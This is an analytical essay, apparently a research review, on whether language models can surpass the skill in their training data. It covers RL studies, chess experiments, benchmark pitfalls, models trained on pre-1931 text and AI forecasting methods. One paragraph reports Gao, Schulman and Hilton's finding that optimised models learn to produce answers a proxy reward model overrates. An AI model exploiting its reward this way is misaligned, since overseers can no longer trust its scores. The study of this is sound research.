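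No number of failures can prove that a model has no chance of solving a problem. After 256 failures, its success rate could still be about 1 percent. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can reach new solutions by improving steps the model already knows. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training makes each step 95 percent reliable, the model will succeed about 36 percent of the time. It can then solve a problem that was out of reach in practice, without having learned any new kind of step.

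### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities. A survey from February, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the question unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. In May, *AGPO* (2026) still started from Yue and colleagues' conclusion. In June, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued that training can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

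When training leaves a model unable to solve problems it could solve before, much recent work treats this as a fixable fault in the training method. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is good at making common correct solutions reliable, but not at keeping rare ones or finding new ones. In its experiments, most of the advantage of a new training method came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the starting model could already solve.

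Reinforcement learning may also favour some kinds of solution over others. In a preliminary study of formal theorem proving, Park and colleagues found that a model trained this way tended towards proofs that divide into parts of similar size, and away from those that leave a complicated part until last. If important proofs are of the second kind, more of the same training may not help to find them.

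The evidence suggests that the usual methods mainly make models more reliable and cause them to lose some solutions, but that models can also learn to solve problems that were previously out of reach in practice. The gains are clearest on tasks the model had rarely practised, such as Boxnet. Park and colleagues' number puzzles are similar, since the untrained models very rarely used the withheld kinds of solution on the right puzzles.

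Nearly all of this research used models with at most 32 billion parameters and much less training than the leading companies can afford. Chen, Zheng and colleagues, for example, trained one kind of model on about 7,500 problems. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does in the largest models.

### Open problems in mathematics

The largest models can now solve some problems that have no published solution. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a set of 68 open mathematics problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, solved two of them within a fixed budget. It reportedly solved five across all attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000.

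If no solution existed in any form, the model can't have copied one from its training data. This makes the result stronger evidence of upward generalisation than a high exam score, even though the model failed on more than 90 percent of the problems. It doesn't prove that the model is a better mathematician than the people it learned from, because some open problems have received little attention and a specialist might solve them with enough time.

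On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026), they include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check each step. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

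A correct Lean proof leaves very little doubt that a formal statement is true, but people still have to check that the statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the result is new and important. Mathematicians have had almost no time to do this for 722 manuscripts. It would also help to know how many problems the model attempted, since 722 successes out of 1,000 attempts would mean something very different from 722 out of a million.

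These results don't show which of the four views is right about how AI systems surpass their training data. The models may have combined methods from specialists who never worked together, which would fit the pooling view. They may also have succeeded because they made many long attempts, or because reinforcement learning taught them better ways to look for proofs. All of these probably contributed, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the models' training for outsiders to tell how much each one did.

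To isolate the effect of reward, researchers would need to compare the model with a version saved before reinforcement learning. They could give both versions the same problems, tools and computation, and check every proof formally to rule out lucky guesses. If the earlier version also solved some of the problems, though less often, reward would mainly have made existing ability more reliable. If it never came close, even with many more attempts, that would be much better evidence that reward had added something new. Researchers would also need to search the training data for partial solutions. Only the developer can currently run this comparison.

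### Subjects without a cheap verifier

Mathematics and programming suit the loop because software can check an answer within seconds. No such check exists for a legal strategy, a company's plans or a theory in history. Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn from measurable results instead. For example, a health assistant could earn reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and exercise, and the user's reported satisfaction could adjust how much each measure counts.

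Real results can take a long time. AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games, whereas a business plan might produce one result in a year, and luck or the wider economy could determine much of it. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time and give drug trials as an example. A model can sometimes avoid the delay by practising forecasts on past events whose outcomes are known but missing from its training text. But this works only if the model's choices would not have changed the outcome, so it can't test a plan that nobody carried out.

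Developers can also use predicted human ratings as the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using one large scoring model in place of human judges and training smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a language model's answers for a smaller model's scores, the large model's scores rose at first, then fell as the language model learned to produce answers that the smaller model overrated. The decline came later when the imitating model was larger or trained on more data. The loop can therefore produce improvement with an imperfect verifier, but it can't safely run for as long as AlphaGo Zero's did.

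Another possibility is that skill learned in mathematics carries over to subjects that are hard to check. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also did well on other kinds of task, while training on worked solutions often damaged general abilities. However, among more than 20 publicly available models, most of those that had improved at mathematics did not carry the improvement over to other subjects.

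This is encouraging evidence that reward in one subject can help in another. But the tests measured performance on ordinary tasks, such as answering science questions, planning and following instructions, not whether a model could outperform the best people in a field. A model could reason better about law after training on mathematics and still be limited by what lawyers have written, because its training included no reward signal showing when a lawyer was wrong.

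## Why upward generalisation is hard to measure

To claim that a model has generalised upward, researchers have to compare its performance with the level of skill in its training data. Both are hard to measure, and an error in either measurement can create a false case of upward generalisation or hide a real one.

### The best work in the data is seldom known

Few developers publish their training sets, so outsiders rarely know the best work a language model has learned from. Some of that work may come from machines. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, examined several language models trained on chess. One of them, ChessGPT, learned from web material that included games by chess engines as well as people. If ChessGPT beat every person in its data, it might only be copying the engines.

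Another model, ChessLLM, learned from positions in which Stockfish had picked the best move. At full strength, Stockfish beats any person. By Tang's calculation, ChessLLM reached a rating of 1530 against weakened versions of Stockfish when it had ten tries at each move. It therefore played far below the level of its data, although its developers took its results in these games as evidence that it could extrapolate.

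A model's test score depends on the kind of examples it trained on as well as their quality. Tang trained small models called KinGPT on chess positions paired with the best move. One version learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions, and another from about 55,000 positions in Stockfish's games. On 300 checkmate puzzles, the puzzle-trained version found a right move in 82 percent of positions and the Stockfish-trained version in 2 percent. The Stockfish-trained version had far less data, which may explain part of the gap. But the puzzle-trained version also did much better than ChessGPT, which scored 28 percent despite having over 100 times as many parameters. A high puzzle score may therefore reflect little more than practice on millions of similar puzzles.

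The best remedy is to train a model from scratch on data that researchers can inspect, as Zhang and colleagues did with chess games. Training a large language model this way is expensive, and few groups have tried it.

### A cap on players lets strong moves through

The rating caps that Zhang and colleagues used limit how well players do over many games, but weak players still make plenty of strong moves. The model capped at 1000 gives a rough idea of how many, because at a temperature of 1 it plays much as the people in its data did. At that setting, 44 percent of its moves were among Stockfish's top three choices and 56 percent were among the top five, in a game where a position typically has about 30 legal moves.

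The cap therefore removed consistently good players from the training data but left good moves in it. This is enough to test whether a model can play more consistently than its demonstrators. Researchers would need to remove a whole class of examples, whoever produced them, to test whether the model can find moves its demonstrators could not.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) did something similar in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a network on about 525 million positions labelled with Stockfish's choice of move, after removing every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or with two bishops of one colour on squares of the same colour. A program can check this rule exactly, so they could be sure none of these positions remained.

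The model's rating is also uncertain because it depends on the ratings that Zhang and colleagues calculated for Stockfish. Their rating for Stockfish's weakest level, 1552, was uncertain by about 45 points. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1000 would score only about 4 points in 100 games against that level, so ratings near the lowest cap depend on very few wins or draws. Ratings near 1500 are more reliable. The ratings also reflect how well a model kept track of the board, because repeated illegal moves counted as a loss.

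A learner's measured skill depends on its opponents, because a weakened engine makes different mistakes from a person. Mészáros and colleagues tested their network on ordinary chess and on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people and other programs, it was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that the shuffle hurts people too, because they rely on memorised openings, while Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games.

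The rating was slightly higher in Chess960 (1571) than in ordinary chess (1550), but this is misleading, because it was better than only 42.9 percent of Chess960 players, compared with 48.5 percent of ordinary chess players. The fairest test would have a model play the group of people whose games it learned from, at the same speed and under the same rules.

### People and models find different things hard

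Researchers can rank problems by how often people fail, how often models fail or how many steps a solution takes. These rankings often differ. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave the same tests to children and to models that work with images and text. Mostly the same tests were harder for both groups, but within a test, how hard a question was for children was only weakly related to how hard it was for models. The children did better than the models at addition and worse at fractions.

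Word puzzles show larger disagreements between human and model difficulty, in both directions. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80 percent of people found words such as "data" and "papa", which the models missed over 92 percent of the time. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 items that all three human judgments had got wrong. These items were the hardest in the test by a human scale but evidently not very hard for this model, so its success is weak evidence that it exceeded the difficulty of its training data.

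Models are also bad at estimating what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared their estimates with the actual difficulty of exam questions for students. The correlation was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, where 1 would be a perfect match. A problem's length is an unreliable guide to difficulty too, since some River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs were easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro than others with five.

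The best remedy is to make problems harder by a known change, such as adding one step, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Researchers should also report how often people and other models solve each problem. A result that holds on all three measures of difficulty is much more convincing than one that depends on which measure is used.

### Scores depend on the compute allowed

A model may fail a hard problem only because it ran out of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this matters. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In their main experiment, they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The models could replace earlier work with a summary when it grew too long, and could submit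 up to 999 answers in each run. The table shows how much scores rose, on average, between the usual limit and the new one:

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New token limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
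| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Still, a study that used only the usual limits would have underestimated what some models could do. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while the newer models' scores generally kept rising as the limit increased. A low limit can therefore understate newer models' ability more than older models' and make progress look slower than it is.

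McFadyen and colleagues also asked whether newer models solve new tasks or just solve the old ones with fewer tokens. They counted a task as solvable by a model if at least two separate runs solved it, which makes a lucky success less likely to count. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which included a set of cybersecurity tasks. The gains were clearly concentrated on harder tasks on three of the six benchmarks. Newer models used fewer tokens per solution on only four.

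The rules for submitting answers matter as much as the number of tokens. In half of the runs, the models learned whether each answer was right, which gave them a perfect verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Even the 9-point gain is inflated, because a run earned credit for any correct answer, including one the model later replaced with a wrong one. Pass@k scores are inflated for the same reason. Counting only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback lowered scores on most benchmarks.

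McFadyen and colleagues recommend that researchers report scores across a range of budgets and compare models over the same range. To measure upward generalisation, researchers would also need to record how long the demonstrators worked.

### Answer keys made by people

Suppose a specialist writes the answer key for a 100-question test and gets 10 answers wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90, while a model that copies all the specialist's answers, including the mistakes, scores 100. The test then ranks the second model higher, even though the first has surpassed the specialist.

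HealthBench has a milder form of this problem. It grades medical answers against criteria written by doctors, so sound advice that the doctors didn't think of earns no points. But this ceiling doesn't explain why extra tokens helped so little, since the median score was only 0.38 out of 1.

The remedy is an answer key from a source more reliable than the people and models being tested. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark of 100 new positions, uses Stockfish as that source. A program started each game with six random moves for each side, then had Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then looked for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. The program removed positions where that move was an obvious capture.

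Epoch AI also had five chess players each try 20 of the puzzles:

| Player's rating | Correct answers (percent) | Average minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75 | 2.0 |
| 2265 | 50 | 3.2 |
| 2035 | 75 | not reported |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40 | 6.8 |
| 1700 | 47 | 6.5 |

Both people and models can improve a long way before they reach the limit of this answer key. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, no leading model scored above 40 percent. But there are too few human results to tell what rating a given score represents. A player rated 2035 solved five more puzzles than one rated 2265, a gap that could easily be luck.

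The benchmark also counted running out of tokens without submitting an answer as a failure, and an outside audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often did this. In a new version of the test, a model that runs out of tokens has to answer immediately. The models can use a million tokens on a puzzle that takes a person a few minutes, so even a fair score does not show whether models or people are better in the same amount of time.

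Few subjects have an answer checker as reliable as Stockfish is for chess. When people have to write the answer key, researchers could ask several independent experts to review each question where the model disagrees with the key, without telling them which answer came from the model.

### Fewer mistakes or a new skill?

Suppose 100 people each answer 60 percent of questions correctly, and a model trained on their answers scores 80 percent. The model has outperformed everyone it learned from, but a vote among the same people might also score 80 percent. In that case, the model may have only removed their individual mistakes.

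It is easy to confuse removing errors with combining skills. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their chess models removed errors. Mészáros and colleagues describe the same result as a model that also combines different players' strengths into new and better strategies. They cite Abreu and colleagues for this, but that study demonstrated combining skills with invented facts, not chess.

A useful control would compare the model's choice with the demonstrators' most popular choice. In chess, recorded games allow this only for common positions, but each sample that Zhang and colleagues drew had about 2,700 to 3,200 positions with more than 100 recorded moves. For rarer positions, researchers could ask 50 players with similar ratings to choose a move.

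If the model's moves are no better than those chosen by a vote among its demonstrators, error removal is enough to explain its success. If they are better, the model may still only have learned which players to follow in which positions. So it should also have to beat a team that gives each question to the demonstrator with the best record on that type of question. Crediting the team whenever any demonstrator is right would make the test too strict, because if 100 people guess at random among ten options, at least one will almost always be right.

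### Chess positions unlike those in training

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested commercial models without access to their training data. They estimated how much earlier play a model could draw on in each position, and built three sets of 500:

- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
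- Intermediate positions came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

To measure the quality of a move, the researchers used Stockfish to calculate how much it worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that maximum. These are the results for two recent models, with little or no reasoning before they answered:

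| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| Intermediate | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Unfamiliar | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them should be able to apply them anywhere. Claude's figures partly reflect badly written answers, which made up 14.4 percent of its responses and counted as illegal moves. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers read each move from a second notation the models also had to supply.

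The evidence about move quality is weaker, because unfamiliar positions may be harder. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, had an average loss of 4 on its best set and 54 on its worst, a ratio of about 14. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a similar ratio, about 16, between the unfamiliar and familiar sets. The random positions would have been unusual for Leela too, but its losses are hard to explain by a lack of human games to remember. The study also had no human players for comparison.

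Pleiss and colleagues found that when GPT-5 reasoned for longer, its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 in familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 in unfamiliar ones. Reasoning helped a great deal in both but did not close the gap. The ratio between the losses rose from 16 to 25, which the researchers interpret pessimistically, as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. The results do not show that reasoning works mainly by improving recall, because the loss in unfamiliar positions fell by nearly two thirds and the absolute improvement was larger there.

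The network trained by Mészáros and colleagues did much better with the rules of chess. It made legal moves in at least 97 percent of positions of the kinds removed from its training data, and it solved 55 percent of puzzles from those positions, compared with 59 percent of ordinary puzzles. The rules it learned applied far outside its data, but its ability to choose good moves did not extend as far. In an extreme test with up to 15 white knights, 90 percent of its moves were still legal, but only 2 percent matched Stockfish's first choice.

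The two studies' results differ partly because one tested commercial models, while the other tested a network trained only on chess, with hundreds of millions of positions. Neither study tests transcendence, since the network learned from Stockfish and nobody knows how strong the best play in the commercial models' training data was. Both test how models handle new positions, which are not necessarily harder than familiar ones. To test whether models can handle harder problems, researchers would have to vary novelty and difficulty separately.

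### Language models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a certain year can't have read about later discoveries, as long as no later text slipped into its training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of compute.

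They then tested pairs of old-text and modern models, at several sizes, on short programming problems in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s. They gave each model a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, but they solved some problems and improved slowly with size. In one case, the input included a function that shifts every letter forward by five places, and an old-text model wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

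The models' correct programs were all simple single lines or small changes to the examples. They are evidence that a model can do something absent from its training data, because Python did not exist in 1930. But the examples in the input supplied most of what the model needed.

The date limit is also hard to enforce. Old documents can have the wrong date or a modern introduction. Despite filtering, the 13-billion-parameter model could still give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,344 historical events to check for such leaks. It measures both a model's knowledge of history and whether that knowledge extends past its cut-off. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that asking a modern model to pretend it lives in the past is not a good substitute, because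 this does not reliably remove later knowledge.

The twin is also an imperfect control. Researchers get most old text from software that reads scanned pages and makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. When an old-text model does worse than its twin, the cause may be scanning errors as much as missing knowledge.

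These models could eventually support a much stronger test. Levine and colleagues mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Researchers could grade the model's answers against later science, so the people in the training data wouldn't limit its score. They would still have to check how much of the groundwork was already in print. A cut-off also limits the discoveries in the training data but not the skill, since text from before 1931 includes the work of many great mathematicians and physicists.

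Researchers could also run such tests on several other model families. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists Ranke-4B, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with a cut-off for every year from 1999 to 2024. A series of cut-offs would let researchers see whether models become able to solve a problem before people publish the solution or only afterwards. However, most of these models are small by current standards.

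### From small models to large ones

Most of the cleanest experiments use small models, because researchers can afford to train them from scratch. Pleiss and colleagues are unsure whether these findings apply to the largest models, since scale can change how a model behaves. The evidence is mixed. Easy examples were about equally useful to small and large Llama 2 models, but a weak-to-strong method that worked well on small models had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

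Positive results from small models carry over to larger ones better than negative results do, at least as proof that something is possible. If a small network surpasses its demonstrators by imitation, imitation does not always stop at their level, but a network that fails may just have been too small. The old-text models did slowly improve at Python, which is a reason not to treat one small model's failure as a permanent limit.

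A larger model trained on more data copies its demonstrators more closely, so any advantage a small model gets from failing to copy their mistakes could shrink as models grow. An experiment at one size can't show whether this happens, so researchers should repeat it at several sizes and report how the result changes.

### A design for a sound study

A sound study could use chess puzzles in which one side can force checkmate within a known number of moves. The training puzzles would take one, two or three moves, and the test puzzles four to eight. A program that searches every possibility can find each puzzle's length, so the limit on training difficulty would not depend on anyone's rating. The researchers would also have to remove any training position that arises partway through a test puzzle.

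The demonstrators would be 100 simple chess programs. Each would search three moves ahead but overlook certain kinds of move, such as knight retreats or queen sacrifices, and all of them would share one blind spot. Because the demonstrators are programs, the researchers could run them on every test puzzle and calculate the scores of the best demonstrator, the vote, and a team in which each type of puzzle goes to the program with the best record on it.

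The researchers would train four copies of a network, none of which had learned any chess before:

1. The first copy learns from the demonstrators' answers to the short puzzles.
2. The second learns from correct answers to the same puzzles, which shows how much the demonstrators' mistakes matter.
3. The third learns from correct answers to an equal number of puzzles of all lengths, which shows whether the network can solve long ones at all.
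4. The fourth starts as a duplicate of the first, then trains by reinforcement learning on the same short puzzles.

Each copy would make 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts at every test puzzle. The main score would use its most frequent answer, so that it gets no outside help, and a separate score would measure its performance with a perfect verifier. The network would repeat its layers, as a looped transformer does, so the researchers could also run it for longer than in training. The demonstrators would get the same increases in computation, which they could use to look further ahead.

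The number of moves would be the main scale of difficulty. Pleiss and colleagues suggest matching positions by their pieces and number of legal moves, to help ensure that longer puzzles aren't harder merely because the board is more crowded. To provide the other two scales, rated players and unrelated models would attempt a sample of the puzzles, and the researchers would record the time or tokens they used. About 1,500 puzzles of each length would be enough to detect a five-point difference between two scores roughly four times out of five. The researchers would repeat everything with networks of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters, using several random starting points for each.

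They would publish their interpretation of each possible result before they began:

| Result on the longer puzzles | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The first copy beats the best demonstrator but not the vote | The model has removed errors |
| It beats the vote but not the team | It may have learned which demonstrator to follow |
| It beats the team at equal compute, on several lengths and in most runs | Strong evidence for upward generalisation from imitation |
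| The first two copies fail at every size and budget, but the third succeeds | Strong evidence against it on this task |
| The first copy fails, but the second succeeds | The demonstrators' mistakes are the obstacle, not the length of the puzzles |
| Only the fourth copy overcomes the shared blind spot | Reward has added something that the demonstrations lacked |
| The third copy also fails | No conclusion, because the network may be unable to learn the task |

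A positive result would not show that language models can do the same in law or history, where no program can check every possibility. To test that, researchers could train models of several sizes on text from before a cut-off date, train matching models on modern text, and give both sets problems that people solved only after the cut-off. The two sets of text would have to be equally clean, and researchers would have to discard any problem whose solution the models trained on older text might have seen.

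## What forecasts assume about upward generalisation

Forecasters predict future AI systems from what current ones can do, or from how much computation developers will be able to afford. Either way, they must assume something about how far a system's skill extends past the tasks it trained on. They do not always state this assumption, and it enters three well-known methods at different steps.

### Biological anchors

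Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, a draft from 2020, uses the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. In the versions based on training neural networks, the total is roughly a product of three numbers:

$$C = F \times H \times N$$

$F$ is the computation the model uses per second of experience, which Cotra bases on the brain. $N$ is the number of training samples, which grows with the size of the model. $H$ is the effective horizon length, meaning how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. This is almost immediate when the task is predicting the next word, but might take months when the task is running a company. Cotra considers values of $H$ from about a second to about 30 years.

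The forecast depends heavily on $H$. With invented values of $10^{15}$ for $F$ and $10^{13}$ for $N$, training takes $10^{28}$ operations if $H$ is one second and $10^{34}$ if $H$ is a million seconds, or about 12 days. If the computation that developers can afford grows tenfold every two years, the longer horizon delays the system by 12 years.

If upward generalisation is strong, developers can train mostly on short tasks and the system will also manage long ones, so $H$ stays small. If it is weak, the training tasks have to be about as long as the work itself, unless developers can give useful feedback partway through. If it works but needs a lot of test-time compute, training may be cheap while running the system is expensive. The formula covers only training, so the date it gives for when such a system could exist may be well before most people can afford to use it.

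Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, also reasons from the brain. He lists what should be enough to match people at any mental task: about $10^{15}$ operations per second to run, $10^{24}$ operations to train, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, and a learning algorithm small enough to fit in the genome. He thinks that, for most tasks, developers already had everything except the algorithm. Evolution found one using at most $10^{45}$ operations, and developers had already used at most $10^{30}$. That leaves 15 tenfold increases in computation, and Erdil assumes each is equally likely to turn up a good enough algorithm. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of them, which gives a 20 percent chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the real chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm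 with more computation.

People regularly solve problems harder than any their teachers set them, so an algorithm as good as the brain's would presumably generalise upward. Even if this reasoning from the brain is right, developers may still have to discover how to achieve that. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but that reasoning from the brain is much better for tasks AI can't do at all.

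### Closeness to human text

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, starts from the mismatch between a model and the people it imitates, the term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ in the proof of Proposition 1. Suppose an ideal judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token gives the judge, on average, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ units of evidence. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 therefore takes about

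$$n \approx \frac{\ln 100}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

tokens. If the mismatch is 0.01 per token, the judge needs about 460 tokens. At 0.001, the judge needs about 4,600, roughly the length of a short scientific paper. Past experiments show how the mismatch shrinks as training compute grows, so a forecaster can estimate how much compute a model needs before its papers pass for scientists' papers. The method assumes that a model that can do this can also do the scientists' written work.

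This argument doesn't require a model to surpass anyone. If upward generalisation is weak, the method describes both how models reach human-level work and roughly where progress stops, much like the forecast that progress will slow once models match human text almost perfectly. If it is strong, a model may learn to do the work well before its writing could pass for a scientist's, in which case the method overestimates the compute needed. If longer reasoning makes harder work possible, the estimate leaves out much of the compute, because it counts only training.

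A small average mismatch can also hide a large failure. Over 5,000 tokens, an average of 0.001 per token adds up to 5 units, and all 5 could fall on the few tokens that contain the paper's main idea.

### Extending METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which it should succeed at a given rate. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, researchers time people on each task, run the model several times on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

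$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50 percent horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers found that the 50 percent horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) calculates from METR's newer estimates that growth has sped up to tenfold per year, or a doubling every three and a half to four months.

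Forecasters extend this line to tasks that take weeks or months. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires about 3.4 doublings. That would take 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and two years if it doubles every seven.

The line connects different models, and each may have trained on longer tasks than the one before, so the line doesn't show whether any of them generalised upward. If upward generalisation is weak, developers have to supply practice tasks of every new length. Growth should then slow, because month-long tasks provide few attempts and slow feedback. If upward generalisation is expensive, the line may continue, but at prices few customers would pay. If it is strong, skill learned on day-long tasks carries over to month-long ones, and growth can continue without practice at each new length.

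### What longer tasks could cost

An invented example shows why cost matters. Suppose the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, or eightfold in a year. If cost grows with the square of length, a task at the new limit costs 64 times as much as one at the old limit. Even after a tenfold fall in the price of compute, it still costs 6.4 times as much.

A person also charges more for a longer task. Suppose AI does a one-hour task for $10 and a person does it for $100. A year later, the person would charge $800 for an eight-hour task. The table shows what AI would charge:

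| How cost grows with length | No fall in price | Fivefold fall | Tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | $80 | $16 | $8 |
| With the square of length | $640 | $128 | $64 |

With the square rule and a tenfold fall in price, AI goes from 10 percent of the human cost to 8 percent, so it becomes slightly more competitive even though each task costs more. With a fivefold fall, AI's cost rises to 16 percent of the human cost, and with an eightfold fall it stays at 10 percent.

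In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined how the cost of AI work was changing in practice. He used a METR chart of how far each model got with different amounts of spending, and divided the cost of a task by the time it takes a person. At their most efficient, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. That is about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, which takes a person less than three times as long. This is a steeper rise than the square rule gives.

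However, this compares tasks for a single model, and a better model can do the longer task before it gets near its limit. Across models, Ord found that those with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which he took as moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable spending. He also noted that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

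Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied to a companion article in which Ord estimated that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute. Epoch AI considers the data behind this estimate too thin, because Ord had to read it mainly from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Its main objection is that the cost of a given task falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At a tenfold annual fall, a task that first costs $50,000 costs $500 two years later.

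Both can be right, because Ord is asking about the longest tasks the newest models can do, and Epoch AI is asking what the same tasks cost later. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and concedes that costs may fall more slowly in future and that cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real work. In the invented example, its range of five- to tenfold includes the break-even point, so we can't tell from the published estimates whether AI would become more or less competitive at the limit of its ability. A forecaster should therefore predict both when AI can first do a task and when it can do it more cheaply than a person.

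Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that rising cost per task is worrying only when it also rises as a share of what a person would charge. If AI costs eight times as much on a task that takes a person eight times as long, it is just doing more work. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on a rise relative to human cost, but it illustrates the point with invented data.

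*Agent economics* considers a much worse case, in which the cost of each success grows exponentially with task length. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of failing in every hour of work and has to start again when it fails. It would complete a ten-hour task about once in 1,000 attempts. If compute became ten times cheaper, the longest task on which the agent could compete with people would grow by only 3.3 hours. Under the square rule, that task would become ten times as long.

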